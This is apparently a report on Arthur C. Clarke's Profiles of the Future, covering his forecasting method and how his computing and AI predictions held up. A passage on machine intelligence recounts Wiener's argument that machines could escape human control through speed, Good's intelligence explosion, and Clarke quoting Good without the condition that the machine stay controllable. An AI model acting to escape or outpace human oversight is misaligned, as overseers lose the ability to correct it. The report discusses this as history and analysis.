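# Arthur C. Clarke's Profiles of the Future: its forecasting method and its predictions about computing and AI

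## What is Profiles of the Future, and why did Clarke think forecasts fail?

*Profiles of the Future: An Inquiry into the Limits of the Possible* (1962) is a nonfiction book about what technology may eventually be able to do. Its author, Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008), was a British science fiction writer. He had taught radar in the Royal Air Force and chaired the British Interplanetary Society, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Clarke, Arthur C*. In 1945 he proposed a network of communications satellites, and the first experimental ones flew while he was in his forties.

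The book began as a series of essays for *Playboy*. Clarke wrote in his last foreword that the series started in 1961, but the publisher's blurb on the book's Goodreads page gives 1959 to 1961. Harper and Row published the collection in 1962. Revised editions followed in 1973 and 1982, and Gollancz published a Millennium Edition in 1999. Arsov (2025) transcribes long passages from this edition in *Quotes*. Clarke changed examples between editions, so a passage that once mentioned a television set later mentions a video recorder.

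Clarke opens by denying that anyone can predict the future in detail. He aims to mark "the boundaries within which possible futures must lie", which he compares to surveying the frontiers of a country whose interior stays unmapped. He keeps to technology because he thinks politics and economics have no general laws to extrapolate from. He also ignores whether a thing takes ten years or ten thousand, since his concern is "with what, not with when". This lets him describe futures that exclude one another. Perfect communication and effortless travel, for example, would each remove much of the need for the other, so he treats each as if the other did not exist. *Welcome to the Future*, Rule Forty-Two's survey of old predictions, reports that the book has seventeen chapters with no firm dates in them. The dates are in a chart at the end, which runs to 2100.

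Before surveying anything, Clarke spends two chapters, both called "Hazards of Prophecy", on how experts had gone wrong.

### Failure of nerve

Clarke called it a failure of nerve when someone has the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they support. He thought this was the more common kind of mistake. His main example is the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, who published "The Outlook for the Flying Machine" in the weekly *Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

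Newcomb had real arguments, and *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the article, reports the one he thought most fundamental. If a builder enlarges a machine without altering its design, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but its wing area grows only with the square. A machine twice as long therefore weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square foot has to carry double the weight. Newcomb also argued, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), that landing would be a problem because only speed holds an aeroplane up. A pilot who slows down begins to fall, and one who stops "falls a dead mass". His famous conclusion appears in *Side-lights on Astronomy*, in a version he pieced together from two magazines. He wrote that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances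 through the air, and he considered the demonstration about as complete as any in physics.

Newcomb's premises are mostly sound, but his conclusion doesn't follow. The cube law applies only when a builder copies one design at a larger scale, and lift also rises with the square of speed. A pilot can land by touching the ground while still moving and slowing to a stop there. Newcomb had also imagined speeds of several hundred feet per second, but a few years into powered flight another astronomer, William Pickering, put the current speed at 40 miles an hour, or about 59 feet per second, in a passage reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions*.

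Clarke gives two different explanations for Newcomb's mistake. In the first chapter he writes that Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics. In the second he writes that the basic facts were available in the work of Cayley, Stringfellow and Chanute, and that Newcomb lacked the courage to face them. Only the lack of courage is a failure of nerve as Clarke defines it. Newcomb did not lack imagination either. In the same 1903 article, according to Today in Science History, he thought the twentieth century would quite likely see natural forces that let people fly between continents faster than a bird, though flight did not need the new physics he was waiting for.

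The rocket cases are easier to check because they include the arithmetic. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton tried to show that shooting at the Moon was impossible. To escape the Earth, a projectile needs a speed of about 7 miles a second. The kinetic energy of a gram at that speed, ½*v*², is 15,180 calories. Nitroglycerine, which he called the most violent explosive, yields less than 1,500 calories per gram. Since the explosive did not have enough energy to lift even itself out of the Earth's gravity, Bickerton concluded that the shot was impossible.

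Clarke finds two errors. The first is to judge a fuel by how violently it explodes. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen gives more energy for its weight than nitroglycerine, as the rocket pioneers Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard had pointed out years before. The second and worse error is to assume that the fuel must escape the Earth's gravity along with the payload. The fuel can burn close to the Earth and pass its energy to the payload, so a ten-to-one shortfall in energy means that each pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of fuel (a good deal more once the tanks and motor are included, as Clarke admits). In 1959 the Soviet probe Lunik II put half a ton on the Moon after burning several hundred tons of fuel, most of which never climbed more than a few miles.

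In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at very roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was faultless, but he assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket would use most of its fuel working against gravity. Clarke concludes that correct equations can't make up for a false initial assumption.

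His largest example is more doubtful. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was "impossible for many years". The bomb weighed five tons, so the rocket would have to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2. The Pentagon virtually abandoned long-range rockets for almost five years. The Soviet Union built the 200-ton rocket and so had a launcher ready for the space race. Clarke calls this the greatest failure of nerve in history. But Bush had ruled out the rocket only "for many years", and the first Soviet intercontinental missile flew in 1957, nearly twelve years later. His forecast was therefore not obviously wrong, although it served his country badly as policy advice.

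### Failure of imagination

Clarke is kinder to the other kind of mistake, the failure of imagination. Forecasters make it when they reason well from the known facts, but a decisive fact is still undiscovered and they don't allow that it might exist.

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to uncover the structure of the atom, said that people who expected to draw power from it were "talking moonshine". *Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay on negative forecasts, quotes the remark. His view was reasonable on the evidence he had. Experimenters could break up nuclei by firing particles at them, but the process used more energy than it released. He did not allow for a reaction that would release more energy than it took to start and then spread. Uranium fission, discovered soon after his death in 1937, is such a reaction. A neutron splits a nucleus, which releases more neutrons that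 can split others. The first chain reaction ran in Chicago in 1942.

Rutherford may not have meant it. *Failures in technology forecasting*, an essay that revisits several of these stock examples, raises the possibility that he was trying to keep attention away from a dangerous idea. If so, the case is weak evidence of how experts reason. Clarke's other example does not have that problem. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that we could never know the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. The spectroscope, which identifies elements from their light, proved him wrong, but Clarke does not blame him for failing to foresee it.

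Since nobody can list the facts still missing, Clarke asks how much of today's technology the best scientists of 1900 would have found incomprehensible as well as incredible. Archimedes or Leonardo could have understood a diesel engine or a helicopter if shown one. They could not have understood a computer or a nuclear reactor, for reasons other than complexity. A physicist of 1890, told that two lumps of a certain metal release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal when brought together suddenly, would have explained that energy must come from chemical reactions, springs, flywheels or some other known source, and that none of these could supply that much.

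From this Clarke draws up a list in two columns. The unexpected column holds things that, as far as he knew, nobody foresaw much in advance, such as X-rays, nuclear energy, photography, sound recording and quantum mechanics. The expected column holds ideas that people had entertained for hundreds or thousands of years, whether or not they had been achieved, including flying machines, submarines and spaceships, but also immortality, invisibility, teleportation and talking with the dead. He included fantasies to make readers ask which of the remaining items were really impossible. In Rule Forty-Two's copy of the list from the 1963 edition, robots and artificial life are in the expected column, while electronics and the transistor, which made modern computers practical, are in the unexpected one. The expected items are mostly things people wished for, and many of the inventions and discoveries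 that made some of them possible are in the unexpected column.

Clarke and others later used "failure of imagination" more broadly than the book does. In a talk of about 1970, Clarke applied it to the British Post Office engineer who saw no use for the telephone because the country had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer knew the relevant science but misjudged what people would do with a machine that already existed. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) extends the phrase further, to researchers who do not foresee the harm their systems may do. This report uses the book's meaning.

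### The three laws and what they license

Clarke concluded from Rutherford's case that too much knowledge can clog the imagination, and he based a rule on this. The 1962 edition calls it "Clarke's Law", and it is now known as his first law: when a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says that it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. In physics and mathematics, Clarke counts anyone over thirty as elderly. The second law appeared in the same chapter as an unnumbered remark: the only way to find the limits of the possible is to go a little way past them into the impossible. Clarke added a third law in the 1973 edition and stopped there, saying that three had been enough for Newton. This law, that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic", first appeared in a 1968 letter to the journal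 *Science*.

Clarke's favourite illustration of his third law, in the 1999 foreword, is a device he himself would not have believed possible in 1962. He would have accepted a book-sized object that held a whole library, but not that it could find any word in an instant and show it in scores of typefaces.

Together, the chapters give a procedure for judging an expert's claim that something is impossible. The forecaster first checks whether the argument rests on a false assumption about known facts. If it doesn't, the forecaster asks whether an undiscovered fact could overturn it. Unless the claim survives both checks, the forecaster keeps the thing on the list of possible futures and follows the extrapolation as far as it goes. This procedure creates a useful presumption against calling things impossible.

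Knowing that an invention is possible does not tell a forecaster when it will arrive. Clarke gives the example of Charles Babbage in the older text that Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* reprints. By Clarke's dating, Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing in 1819. His machine was possible, and he spent much of his fortune on it, but nobody could cut gears precisely enough, and automatic calculation had to wait for the electronics of the 1940s. A forecaster who knew in 1819 that computers were possible could not have known whether they were twenty years away or a hundred and twenty. Clarke had the same trouble with his own dates. In the talk of about 1970 he said that ultra-intelligent machines would "probably" exist by 2001, though the chart in his book puts them near 2080.

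At one point Clarke goes beyond a presumption and writes that anything theoretically possible will be achieved in practice, whatever the technical difficulties, "if it is desired greatly enough". No evidence could count against this claim, because if a technology never arrives, its admirers can always answer that people did not want it enough.

Michael Crichton, then a Harvard student and later a novelist, accepted the claim outright in *The Shape of the Future*, his review of the book for the *Harvard Crimson* in April 1963. He thought most recent prophets were timid and was glad that Clarke was not. He found Clarke not always serious and close to science fiction in places, but admired his explanations as simple without being wrong. His main complaint was that Clarke overrated live television by satellite, since nobody in New York would sit up until three in the morning to watch the Tokyo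 Olympics. Clarke's prediction has held up better than that objection. Crichton treated it as a proven axiom that someone will solve any problem if the need exists and no theory forbids it, and he cited simultaneous discoveries, such as those of Neptune and of evolution, as signs of inevitability. These cases are good evidence that those discoveries were ready to be made, but they are not evidence about the things people needed and never got.

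### Does the argument hold?

Clarke's evidence has the same gap, because he looked for denials that had failed. Measuring how often experts are wrong when they say "impossible" would also require counting the denials that turned out to be right, which few people remember.

*Failures in technology forecasting* makes this point in terms of probability. It challenges how the writers Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky use four cases, which overlap with Clarke's on flight and atomic energy. One hypothesis might be that experts' technology forecasts are right 99% of the time, and another that they are right 1% of the time. Evidence should shift our belief between the two only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. Someone who searches a long record for striking failures will find a handful under either hypothesis, because even a 1% error rate would produce 100 failures in 10,000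 denials. If four forecasts drawn at random had all failed, that would be much stronger evidence that experts are usually wrong.

So Clarke's cases cannot support the frequency claimed in the first law's "very probably wrong". The law's other half, the claim that something is possible, can hardly ever be shown false because it gives no date. Isaac Asimov proposed a limit to the law in 1977, arguing that when the public fervently takes up an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

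The cases are still some evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the essay, pointed out that hand-picked examples can be informative if the pool is small. If there have been only a hundred really important technologies, and two of them, aircraft and nuclear weapons, took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of such technologies do so. That is enough to refute anyone who treats expert denial as proof that a technology is impossible, but it is far too low a rate to support "very probably".

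A second objection accepts Clarke's cases but adds that experts have also often been wrong in announcing that a technology was imminent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), who recommend Clarke's "Hazards of Prophecy" in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list hydrogen cars, anti-ageing therapies, flying cars and moon bases, and, within AI, the self-driving cars promised in 1958 and again in 2016. Perhaps these experts suffered from a failure of imagination too, because they failed to imagine the obstacles. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics who assume that progress will level off in an S-curve owe as much justification as enthusiasts who assume that it will keep growing exponentially.

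Clarke's best reply is that it is harder to establish that a technology is impossible than that it is possible. Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that a technology needs only one way of working, while a denial has to rule out every way, including those nobody has thought of. If ten independent approaches each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A critic can correctly show that each approach will probably fail, but would be wrong to conclude that all of them probably will. Clarke's experts fit this pattern well. Bickerton ruled out one fuel, which had to carry its own weight all the way, and Campbell ruled out one trajectory. The physicist of 1890 could have been right about the conservation of energy, because his mistake was to rely on an incomplete list of energy sources.

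It also shows when to trust an expert who says something is impossible. The claim is very doubtful if the expert has only ruled out the known methods, but more credible if it rests on a law that applies to every method. Gwern allows that a claim based on thermodynamics or information theory may rule out every method at once, and Clarke himself contrasts the light bulb with a "wild-and-woolly dream like perpetual motion".

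Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this asymmetry but deny that it helps with deadlines, and they seem to be right. By multiplying ten conditional probabilities, they estimate a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. This method is open to Gwern's complaint about treating steps as necessary when there may be ways around them, though they reply that they kept the steps general enough to cover different approaches. Even if their estimate is wrong, a deadline makes success less likely. Ten steps that must all go well, each with a 90% chance, succeed together only about 35% of the time, and delays in money, manufacturing or politics can hold up many approaches at once. *Overconfident Pessimism* argues that people who say a technology is more than fifty years away should, if they know little about the future, widen their estimates in both directions,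 earlier and later. The same advice applies to a chart that gives the date by which each invention will have arrived.

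## What did Clarke predict about machine intelligence, and on what grounds?

Clarke predicted that machines would become intelligent and later become more intelligent than people. He argues for this in the chapter "The Obsolescence of Man" and dates both events in the chart at the end of the book. The chapter gives good reasons to think such machines are possible, but hardly any to expect them in a particular year.

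### The chart and its two dates

The chart's entries range from planetary landings and personal radios to fusion power and the control of heredity. Two people have published partial copies. A pilots' forum member, tinerj, typed out fifteen entries, and Alfonseca (2022), in *Predictions by Arthur C. Clarke until 2020 (and beyond)*, worked from 1963 press clippings. Both copies put artificial intelligence in 2000 and machines more intelligent than people in 2080, but they differ on some other entries.

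| Entry | tinerj | Alfonseca |
|---|---|---|
| Translating machines | 1970 | 1970 |
| Personal radio | 1990 | 1980 |
| Fusion power | 1990 | 1980 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2000 | 2000 |
| Bioengineering | 2020 | 2030 |
| Machine intelligence exceeds ours | 2080 | 2080 |
| World brain | 2100 | 2100 |

The dates differ by ten years in each of these disagreements, and Alfonseca lists nothing under 1990, where tinerj has three entries. Perhaps Clarke placed some entries between two dates and the copyists assigned them to different ones. If so, the date for artificial intelligence could also be off by a decade, although the copies agree on it.

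Clarke seems to have revised the chart along with the book. The bibliography site Author Wars lists the 1962 *Chart of the Future* separately from a second edition of 1973, a third edition of 1982 and a Millennium Edition of 1999. The years 2000 and 2080 should be the original dates, since Alfonseca's clippings are from 1963, but Clarke may have changed them later.

Clarke meant the book as a survey of the possible, and in the 1999 foreword he adds that this does not mean the probable. But on the cover of the 1964 paperback, Bantam advertised "The Most Probable World of Tomorrow" and said the book showed how people will actually live in 2100, when machines will be more intelligent than the most intelligent human beings.

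Clarke comes closest to giving a rule for dating inventions in a remark from the introduction to the 1999 edition, which Arsov transcribes. He writes that, at the present rate of progress, he can't imagine any achievable technical feat taking more than a hundred years. That would put every achievable invention within reach by about 2100, where the chart stops, but it doesn't explain why one should arrive in 2000 and another in 2080.

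### Why Clarke thought machines could surpass people

"The Obsolescence of Man" first appeared in *Playboy* in July 1961 as "Machina ex Deus", according to the index of the science fiction magazine Locus. Clarke begins with the ape-men who picked up sticks and stones about a million years ago. Tool use favoured an upright posture and skilful hands and made large canine teeth unnecessary, so the tool users evolved into human beings and the ape-men died out. Clarke writes that "tools invented man". He expects humans to be replaced in turn, this time by the tools themselves. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because stone tools changed their users through natural selection and never became intelligent themselves.

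Clarke begins his argument by rejecting a common objection of the time, that no machine could be more intelligent than its makers because computers only carry out their programmers' instructions. He calls this wholly fallacious and relies on Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who held that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations. Wiener allowed that people might be able to understand any machine they build, given time. But they may take far longer to work out what a machine is doing than the machine takes to do it, so their criticism may come too late to matter. Clarke infers that even machines less intelligent than people could escape human control through speed alone.

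Wiener's point is still a good one, though it is more about control than intelligence. It also weakens the original objection, because a programmer who can't foresee what a program will do hasn't put every result into it. But it doesn't show how a machine would come to think better than a person. To explain that, Clarke turns to the brain.

Clarke counts about ten billion neurons in the brain and treats each as a switch. In the 1950s a famous neurophysiologist had said that an electronic model of the brain would be as large as the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to cool it. Clarke points out that this calculation assumed vacuum tubes, which the transistor soon replaced. Bickerton made the same mistake about rocket fuel. In the 1962 edition Clarke thought the electronics of the time could fit a computer as complex as the brain on a single floor of the Empire State Building. By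 1999 he had reduced this to the inside of a skull, and a "Stop Press" note changed the skull to a matchbox.

From the start, the book had given the matchbox as the ultimate limit on size. Neurons are bulky and slow compared with the nearly atom-sized components that physics allows. The mathematician John von Neumann had calculated that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient than living ones, and electronic cells were already a million times faster. A designer can often trade speed for size by making one fast component do the work of many slow ones in turn.

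Clarke also argues that living tissue is a poor material for building a mind. His example is the eye, which he describes as a camera made of water and jelly. A reader who closes one eye and stares at the middle letter of the word "photography" can't see the whole word clearly, but the cheapest disposable camera would record all of it. No known animal can detect radio waves or radioactivity. A body also has to grow several billionfold and then continually replace its substance, which uses most of its energy. Clarke concedes that some of these defects are also advantages, because only something that can grow and evolve could have produced intelligence on a lifeless planet. He thinks intelligence that began in living things could later exist outside them.

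Living things have one other obvious advantage, the ability to repair and reproduce themselves, but Clarke expected it to be short-lived. As he explains in his chapter on replicators, von Neumann showed in 1951 that a machine could in principle build any machine, including a copy of itself. Clarke thought machine intelligence would develop furthest in space, because machines can tolerate the cold, the radiation and the centuries of travel that make most of the universe inaccessible to people.

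Clarke was cheerful about what machine intelligence meant for human beings. He foresaw a brief golden age of partnership, and perhaps a merger in which people could lend their consciousness to a spaceship or a submarine, before the organic part became a hindrance. He dismissed the idea of hostile machines as absurd because he thought greater intelligence made beings more cooperative. This is the weakest step in the chapter, because Clarke offers no evidence for it and has just written that intelligence develops "by struggle and conflict". His opening story is also about a species that disappeared after its successor arrived.

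### What supports the dates

Most of these premises support only the claim that thinking machines are possible. The brain is a physical object that thinks, electronic parts can be smaller and faster than neurons, and no law of physics seems to limit thought to living tissue. In a later essay for Playboy, *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), Clarke makes the same case with the example of aeroplanes, which fly better than birds although they are made of very different materials.

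The only part of the chapter that could support a specific date is Clarke's set of figures, updated in later editions, for how many electronic components engineers could pack into a cubic foot. They managed up to a hundred thousand in the 1950s and around a million in the 1960s, and had reached the hundred millions by the 1970s. The brain has ten billion neurons in a tenth of a cubic foot, or a hundred billion per cubic foot, about a thousand times the 1970s figure. If density grew tenfold each decade, as it had from the 1950s to the 1960s, electronics would match the brain's density in thirty years, in the early 2000s. At the hundredfold rate of the following decade, it would take fifteen years, to about 1990.

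Those dates fall on either side of the chart's date for artificial intelligence, but Clarke does not make this calculation, and he drew up the original chart before the 1970s figures existed. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a component. Each neuron has thousands of connections to others. If each connection needs its own component, electronics must improve by at least another factor of a thousand, which adds thirty years at the slower rate.

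A more serious difficulty is that a machine with enough components will not be intelligent until somebody finds out how to organise them. Clarke half admits this when he writes that a brain-sized computer would be feasible "if the problem was merely one of space". He confirms it in his 1999 postscript. When he and Stanley Kubrick were writing the film *2001* in the 1960s, even 1992 had seemed a reasonable date for HAL, its talking computer. Components shrank faster than he had expected, but building anything like HAL proved far harder than any of the enthusiasts had imagined. He found some of their predictions embarrassing to read.

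The chapter's only statement about timing contradicts the chart at the back of the 1962 edition. Clarke asks readers to accept, at least for the sake of argument, that machines may be more intelligent and versatile than people "in the very near future", but the chart places this 118 years away.

### Eighty years or a few months?

The chart leaves about eighty years between artificial intelligence and machines that exceed human intelligence. Clarke did not define the first term, so its date is difficult to check. Alfonseca takes it to mean strong AI, a machine with general intelligence like a person's, but then the gap is hard to reconcile with Clarke's own chapter. If electronic parts are a million times faster than neurons, and thinking speeds up in proportion, a machine as capable as a person could do a year's thinking in about half a minute, and would be unlikely to take eighty years to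 surpass people. The gap is reasonable if Clarke meant machines that do only some of the things that require intelligence in people, such as translating or playing chess.

Three years after the book came out, the British statistician I. J. Good published an argument that makes a long interval look even less likely. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument starts from a machine that is already superior, so it does not strictly establish how long the step from human level would take. But a machine that only matched its designers could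 already help improve itself, and people could then copy it or run it faster.

By 1968 Clarke had adopted this view. In his *Playboy* essay he writes that once machines become intelligent they will improve themselves in "a kind of chain reaction". Ultraintelligent machines would replace merely intelligent ones within a very few computer generations, each of which might last only a few months. He quotes Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, who thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He also quotes Good's statement that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but the version he quotes lacks Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

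Self-improvement alone does not guarantee an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Suppose the first new generation takes six months. Seven generations at that pace take three and a half years, but if each takes twice as long as the last, seven take more than sixty years. Clarke assumed, without giving a reason, that the generations would be short. He could instead have defended his chart by arguing that progress would slow in this way, since machines would still have to run experiments and build factories.

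The 1968 essay sets no date for any of this. Clarke admits that nobody was close to building a machine that could pass Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses by teleprinter and tries to tell whether a person or a machine is replying. But he expects that long before the late twenty-first century, even superior people will be unable to sell their mental abilities. The last people with jobs would be gardeners, construction workers, fishermen and others whose work requires mobility and dexterity.

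### From 2080 to 2020

Clarke's other statements put the arrival of superior machines anywhere from a few decades to more than a century away. In a 1964 BBC broadcast, quoted in Fortune (2024), he said that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future "won't be men or monkeys" but machines. (He also expected people to breed intelligent apes as servants.) In the talk of about 1970 in which he predicted ultra-intelligent machines by 2001, Clarke also said that nobody knew when they would arrive. He mentioned them mainly to exclude them from his forecast, because their arrival would make any other prediction meaningless. He then described a 2001 without them, in which home computers look after the children and fill in tax returns.

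His last date comes from a year-by-year timeline of the twenty-first century that he published in *Reader's Digest* in 2001. In the version reprinted in Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100*, artificial intelligence reaches human level in 2020. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's website carried a similar list that November. In Kurzweil's summary, *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future*, the entry adds that Earth then has two intelligent species, one biological and one nonbiological.

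Clarke's 2020 entry is about machines equal to people and his 2080 entry is about machines superior to them, so the two dates do not show that he brought his forecast forward by sixty years. If the chart's entry for 2000 already meant human-level intelligence, he had moved that forecast back by twenty years, which would fit his disappointment over HAL. He gives no reason for choosing 2020 in either version of the entry.

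Much of the timeline is playful. Prince Harry flies in space in 2013, and Clarke spends his hundredth birthday, in December 2017, as one of the first guests in the Hilton Orbiter, a hotel made from old shuttle fuel tanks. The timeline also has an atomic bomb destroy a city in the developing world in 2009 and a meteor strike the northern ice cap in 2019, though nobody could forecast the year of either event from a trend. Clarke sincerely expected other entries to happen at some point, such as public space flights, which he dated to 2011. Human-level AI is probably one of these, since he had been predicting it for forty years, but he put it in a list whose precise years were often part of the joke.

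## How have the dated predictions about computing and AI held up?

Clarke's dates for communication were roughly right. He predicted translating machines decades too early, and his date for machines surpassing people is probably decades too late.

Some of Clarke's dates are uncertain. In Tim Radford's 2011 *Guardian* review, reposted as SwayBlog's *Profiles of the Future by Arthur C Clarke review*, the global library is due by 2000. tinerj puts it in 2010, and a third reading is 2005, so this may be another entry that Clarke placed between two dates. He may also have changed the date between editions, since Radford was using the 1999 edition. The table gives both dates where the copies differ. "Early" and "late" mean that the real thing arrived before or after Clarke's date.

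| Entry | Clarke's date | Nearest real developments | Error | Does the reading matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating machines | 1970 | Air Force system, 1970; free web translation, 1997; neural translation, 2016 | None to 46 years late | A great deal |
| Personal radio | 1980 or 1990 | Handheld mobile phone, 1983; handheld satellite phone, 1998 | 7 years early to 18 late | Somewhat |
| Artificial intelligence | 2000 | Chess champion, 1997; fluent conversation, 2022; most skilled work, not yet | 3 years early to more than 26 late | Almost entirely |
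| Global library | 2000 or 2010 | Wikipedia, 2001; Google's book scanning, 2004 | 9 years early to 4 late | Only if it must hold every book |
| Robots | 2020 | Driverless taxis, 2020; home humanoids on order, 2025 | None to at least 5 years late | A great deal |
| Human memory copied to a computer | 2050 | None | Open | Little |
| Machine intelligence exceeds ours | 2080 | Chess, 1997; research mathematics, 2026; all work, not yet | 83 or 54 years early, or open | A great deal |
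| World brain | 2100 | The internet, if it counts | About a century early, or open | Entirely |

### Translating machines, 1970

In January 1954, eight years before Clarke's book came out, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer program that translated Russian into English using 250 words and six rules of grammar. According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), an operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards and the machine printed them in English. The program used codes attached to each word to select the English equivalent and determine whether to change the word order. The organisers had picked some sixty sentences to suit the rules. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years.

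Clarke's date of 1970 for translating machines was not daring in 1962. According to Rare Historical Photos' *How a 1962 Book Imagined the Future*, Arnold Barach's *1975: And the Changes to Come*, also published that year, shows a typist feeding stories from *Pravda* into a translating machine.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation at MIT but no longer believed in it. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he considered the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. A program with only a dictionary and a grammar can't determine this. It would need an encyclopaedia's worth of general knowledge, and Bar-Hillel called the idea of supplying one "utterly chimerical".

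In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the American government, reached a similar verdict on practical grounds. In its report, *Language and Machines*, the committee found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. It defined machine translation as producing useful text without a human editor, and wrote that by this definition "there has been no machine translation of general scientific text". Most American funding for machine translation then stopped for about a decade.

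Even so, a translating machine did start work in 1970, when the US Air Force installed Systran, a program that turned Russian technical papers into rough English. From 1977 another program translated Canadian weather bulletins, which use a small vocabulary and few kinds of sentence. The public got its first free web translation service in 1997, when the search engine AltaVista offered Systran under the name Babel Fish, often with comic results.

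Machine translation became dependable after researchers stopped writing the rules by hand and had programs learn from large collections of human translations. Google released a statistical system of this kind in 2006 and switched to neural networks in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu et al., 2016) reported that the switch cut errors by an average of 60% on a set of simple sentences.

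Radford marked Clarke's prediction as wrong. Alfonseca wrote in 2022 that it was starting to come true fifty years late, and that people would have to correct the output for quite a while. The prediction counts as correct only if it is read generously enough to include the Air Force system. A reader of the chart in 1962 would have expected a machine that could produce a readable page on any subject, and by that standard Clarke's date was about 45 years too early.

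Bar-Hillel was right about 1970 but wrong about the long run, the reverse of Clarke's record. He was wrong about the long run because programs eventually learned much of the general knowledge they needed from text. In Clarke's terms, his mistake was a failure of imagination. But for the next forty years, Bar-Hillel's forecast was the better guide for anyone deciding whether to hire translators.

### Personal radio and the global library

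In the chapter "Voices from the Sky", which he reprinted almost unchanged in 1999, Clarke describes personal radio as a transceiver no more trouble to carry than a wristwatch. Its owner could call anyone on Earth by dialling a number, and the system would find the other person automatically, even in mid-ocean or the Sahara. It would also show its owner's position and have an emergency button.

These features arrived one at a time. The first commercial handheld mobile phone received approval in 1983, but it weighed nearly two pounds, cost about $4,000 and worked only near a transmitter. Iridium's handheld satellite phones worked almost anywhere from 1998, but few people bought them and the company went bankrupt the next year. Satellite positioning became common in phones about a decade later, and Apple added an emergency satellite link in 2022. Alfonseca, who dates the entry to 1980, counts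 the mobile phone as a success that reached general use twenty years late. Tinerj's date of 1990 reduces the delay to ten years, and the prediction was good on either date.

Clarke's prediction of a global library held up even better. He wrote that people would call up any document from central libraries and information banks, "from Magna Carta to the current Earth-Moon passenger schedules". The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991, and by 2010 it held most of what an ordinary reader wanted from a reference library. Books are the main exception. Google began scanning library collections in 2004 and had copied more than 40 million volumes by 2019, but it can show only snippets of most of those still in copyright. The technology for Clarke's library therefore arrived on time, but much of the collection stayed closed because of copyright law, and Clarke had deliberately left law and economics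 out of his forecasts.

Clarke's chapter on communications made predictions that his chart left out. The blog review *March Books 8) Profiles of the Future, by Arthur C. Clarke* credits the chapter with foreseeing satellite navigation, fax machines, teleconferencing and ebooks. The magazine *American Heritage*, introducing its reprint of Clarke's *Foreseeing the Future* (1962), adds electronic mail, telecommuting and cheap long-distance calls. Clarke wrote in 1999 that virtually everything in the chapter had happened, far sooner than he had imagined.

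Clarke said he had missed the personal computer. The chapter has executives running their businesses from home through "computer keyboards and information-handling machines", but this equipment only connects them to computers elsewhere. Companies rent space in vast memory banks under the Arizona desert or the Mongolian steppes. This is close to the cloud computing of the 2010s, but it leaves out the thirty years before that, when people bought their own computers and kept their files on them.

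*Profiling the future* (2013) attributes such gaps to the microchip, which led to miniaturisation that hardly any forecaster foresaw. That explanation is too simple for Clarke, who was already writing in 1962 about radios the size of a sugar lump and a computer that had the power of a brain but fit in a matchbox. He foresaw that components would shrink, but not that they would become so cheap that a family could own millions of them.

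He also did not foresee how most of the traffic would travel. In the chapter, satellites carry nearly everything, whereas optical cables on the seabed now carry almost all data between continents. As a result, one of his firmest political predictions, that censorship would become impossible, failed. He reasoned that jamming signals from the sky is almost as hard as blocking starlight. But cables come ashore at known places, so a government that controls the landing points and the companies behind them can filter what passes through, as China has done for more than twenty years.

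### Artificial intelligence, 2000

Since Clarke left "artificial intelligence" undefined, the verdict on this entry moves by decades with the definition a reader chooses.

If Clarke's prediction for 2000 means a machine that does something people had thought required intelligence, his date was slightly late. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. In the 1999 edition, Clarke called the match a turning point and listed chess, translation and musical composition as things that almost everyone had once thought impossible for a computer. But programs had played weaker chess since the 1950s, so he probably had something more general in mind for 2000.

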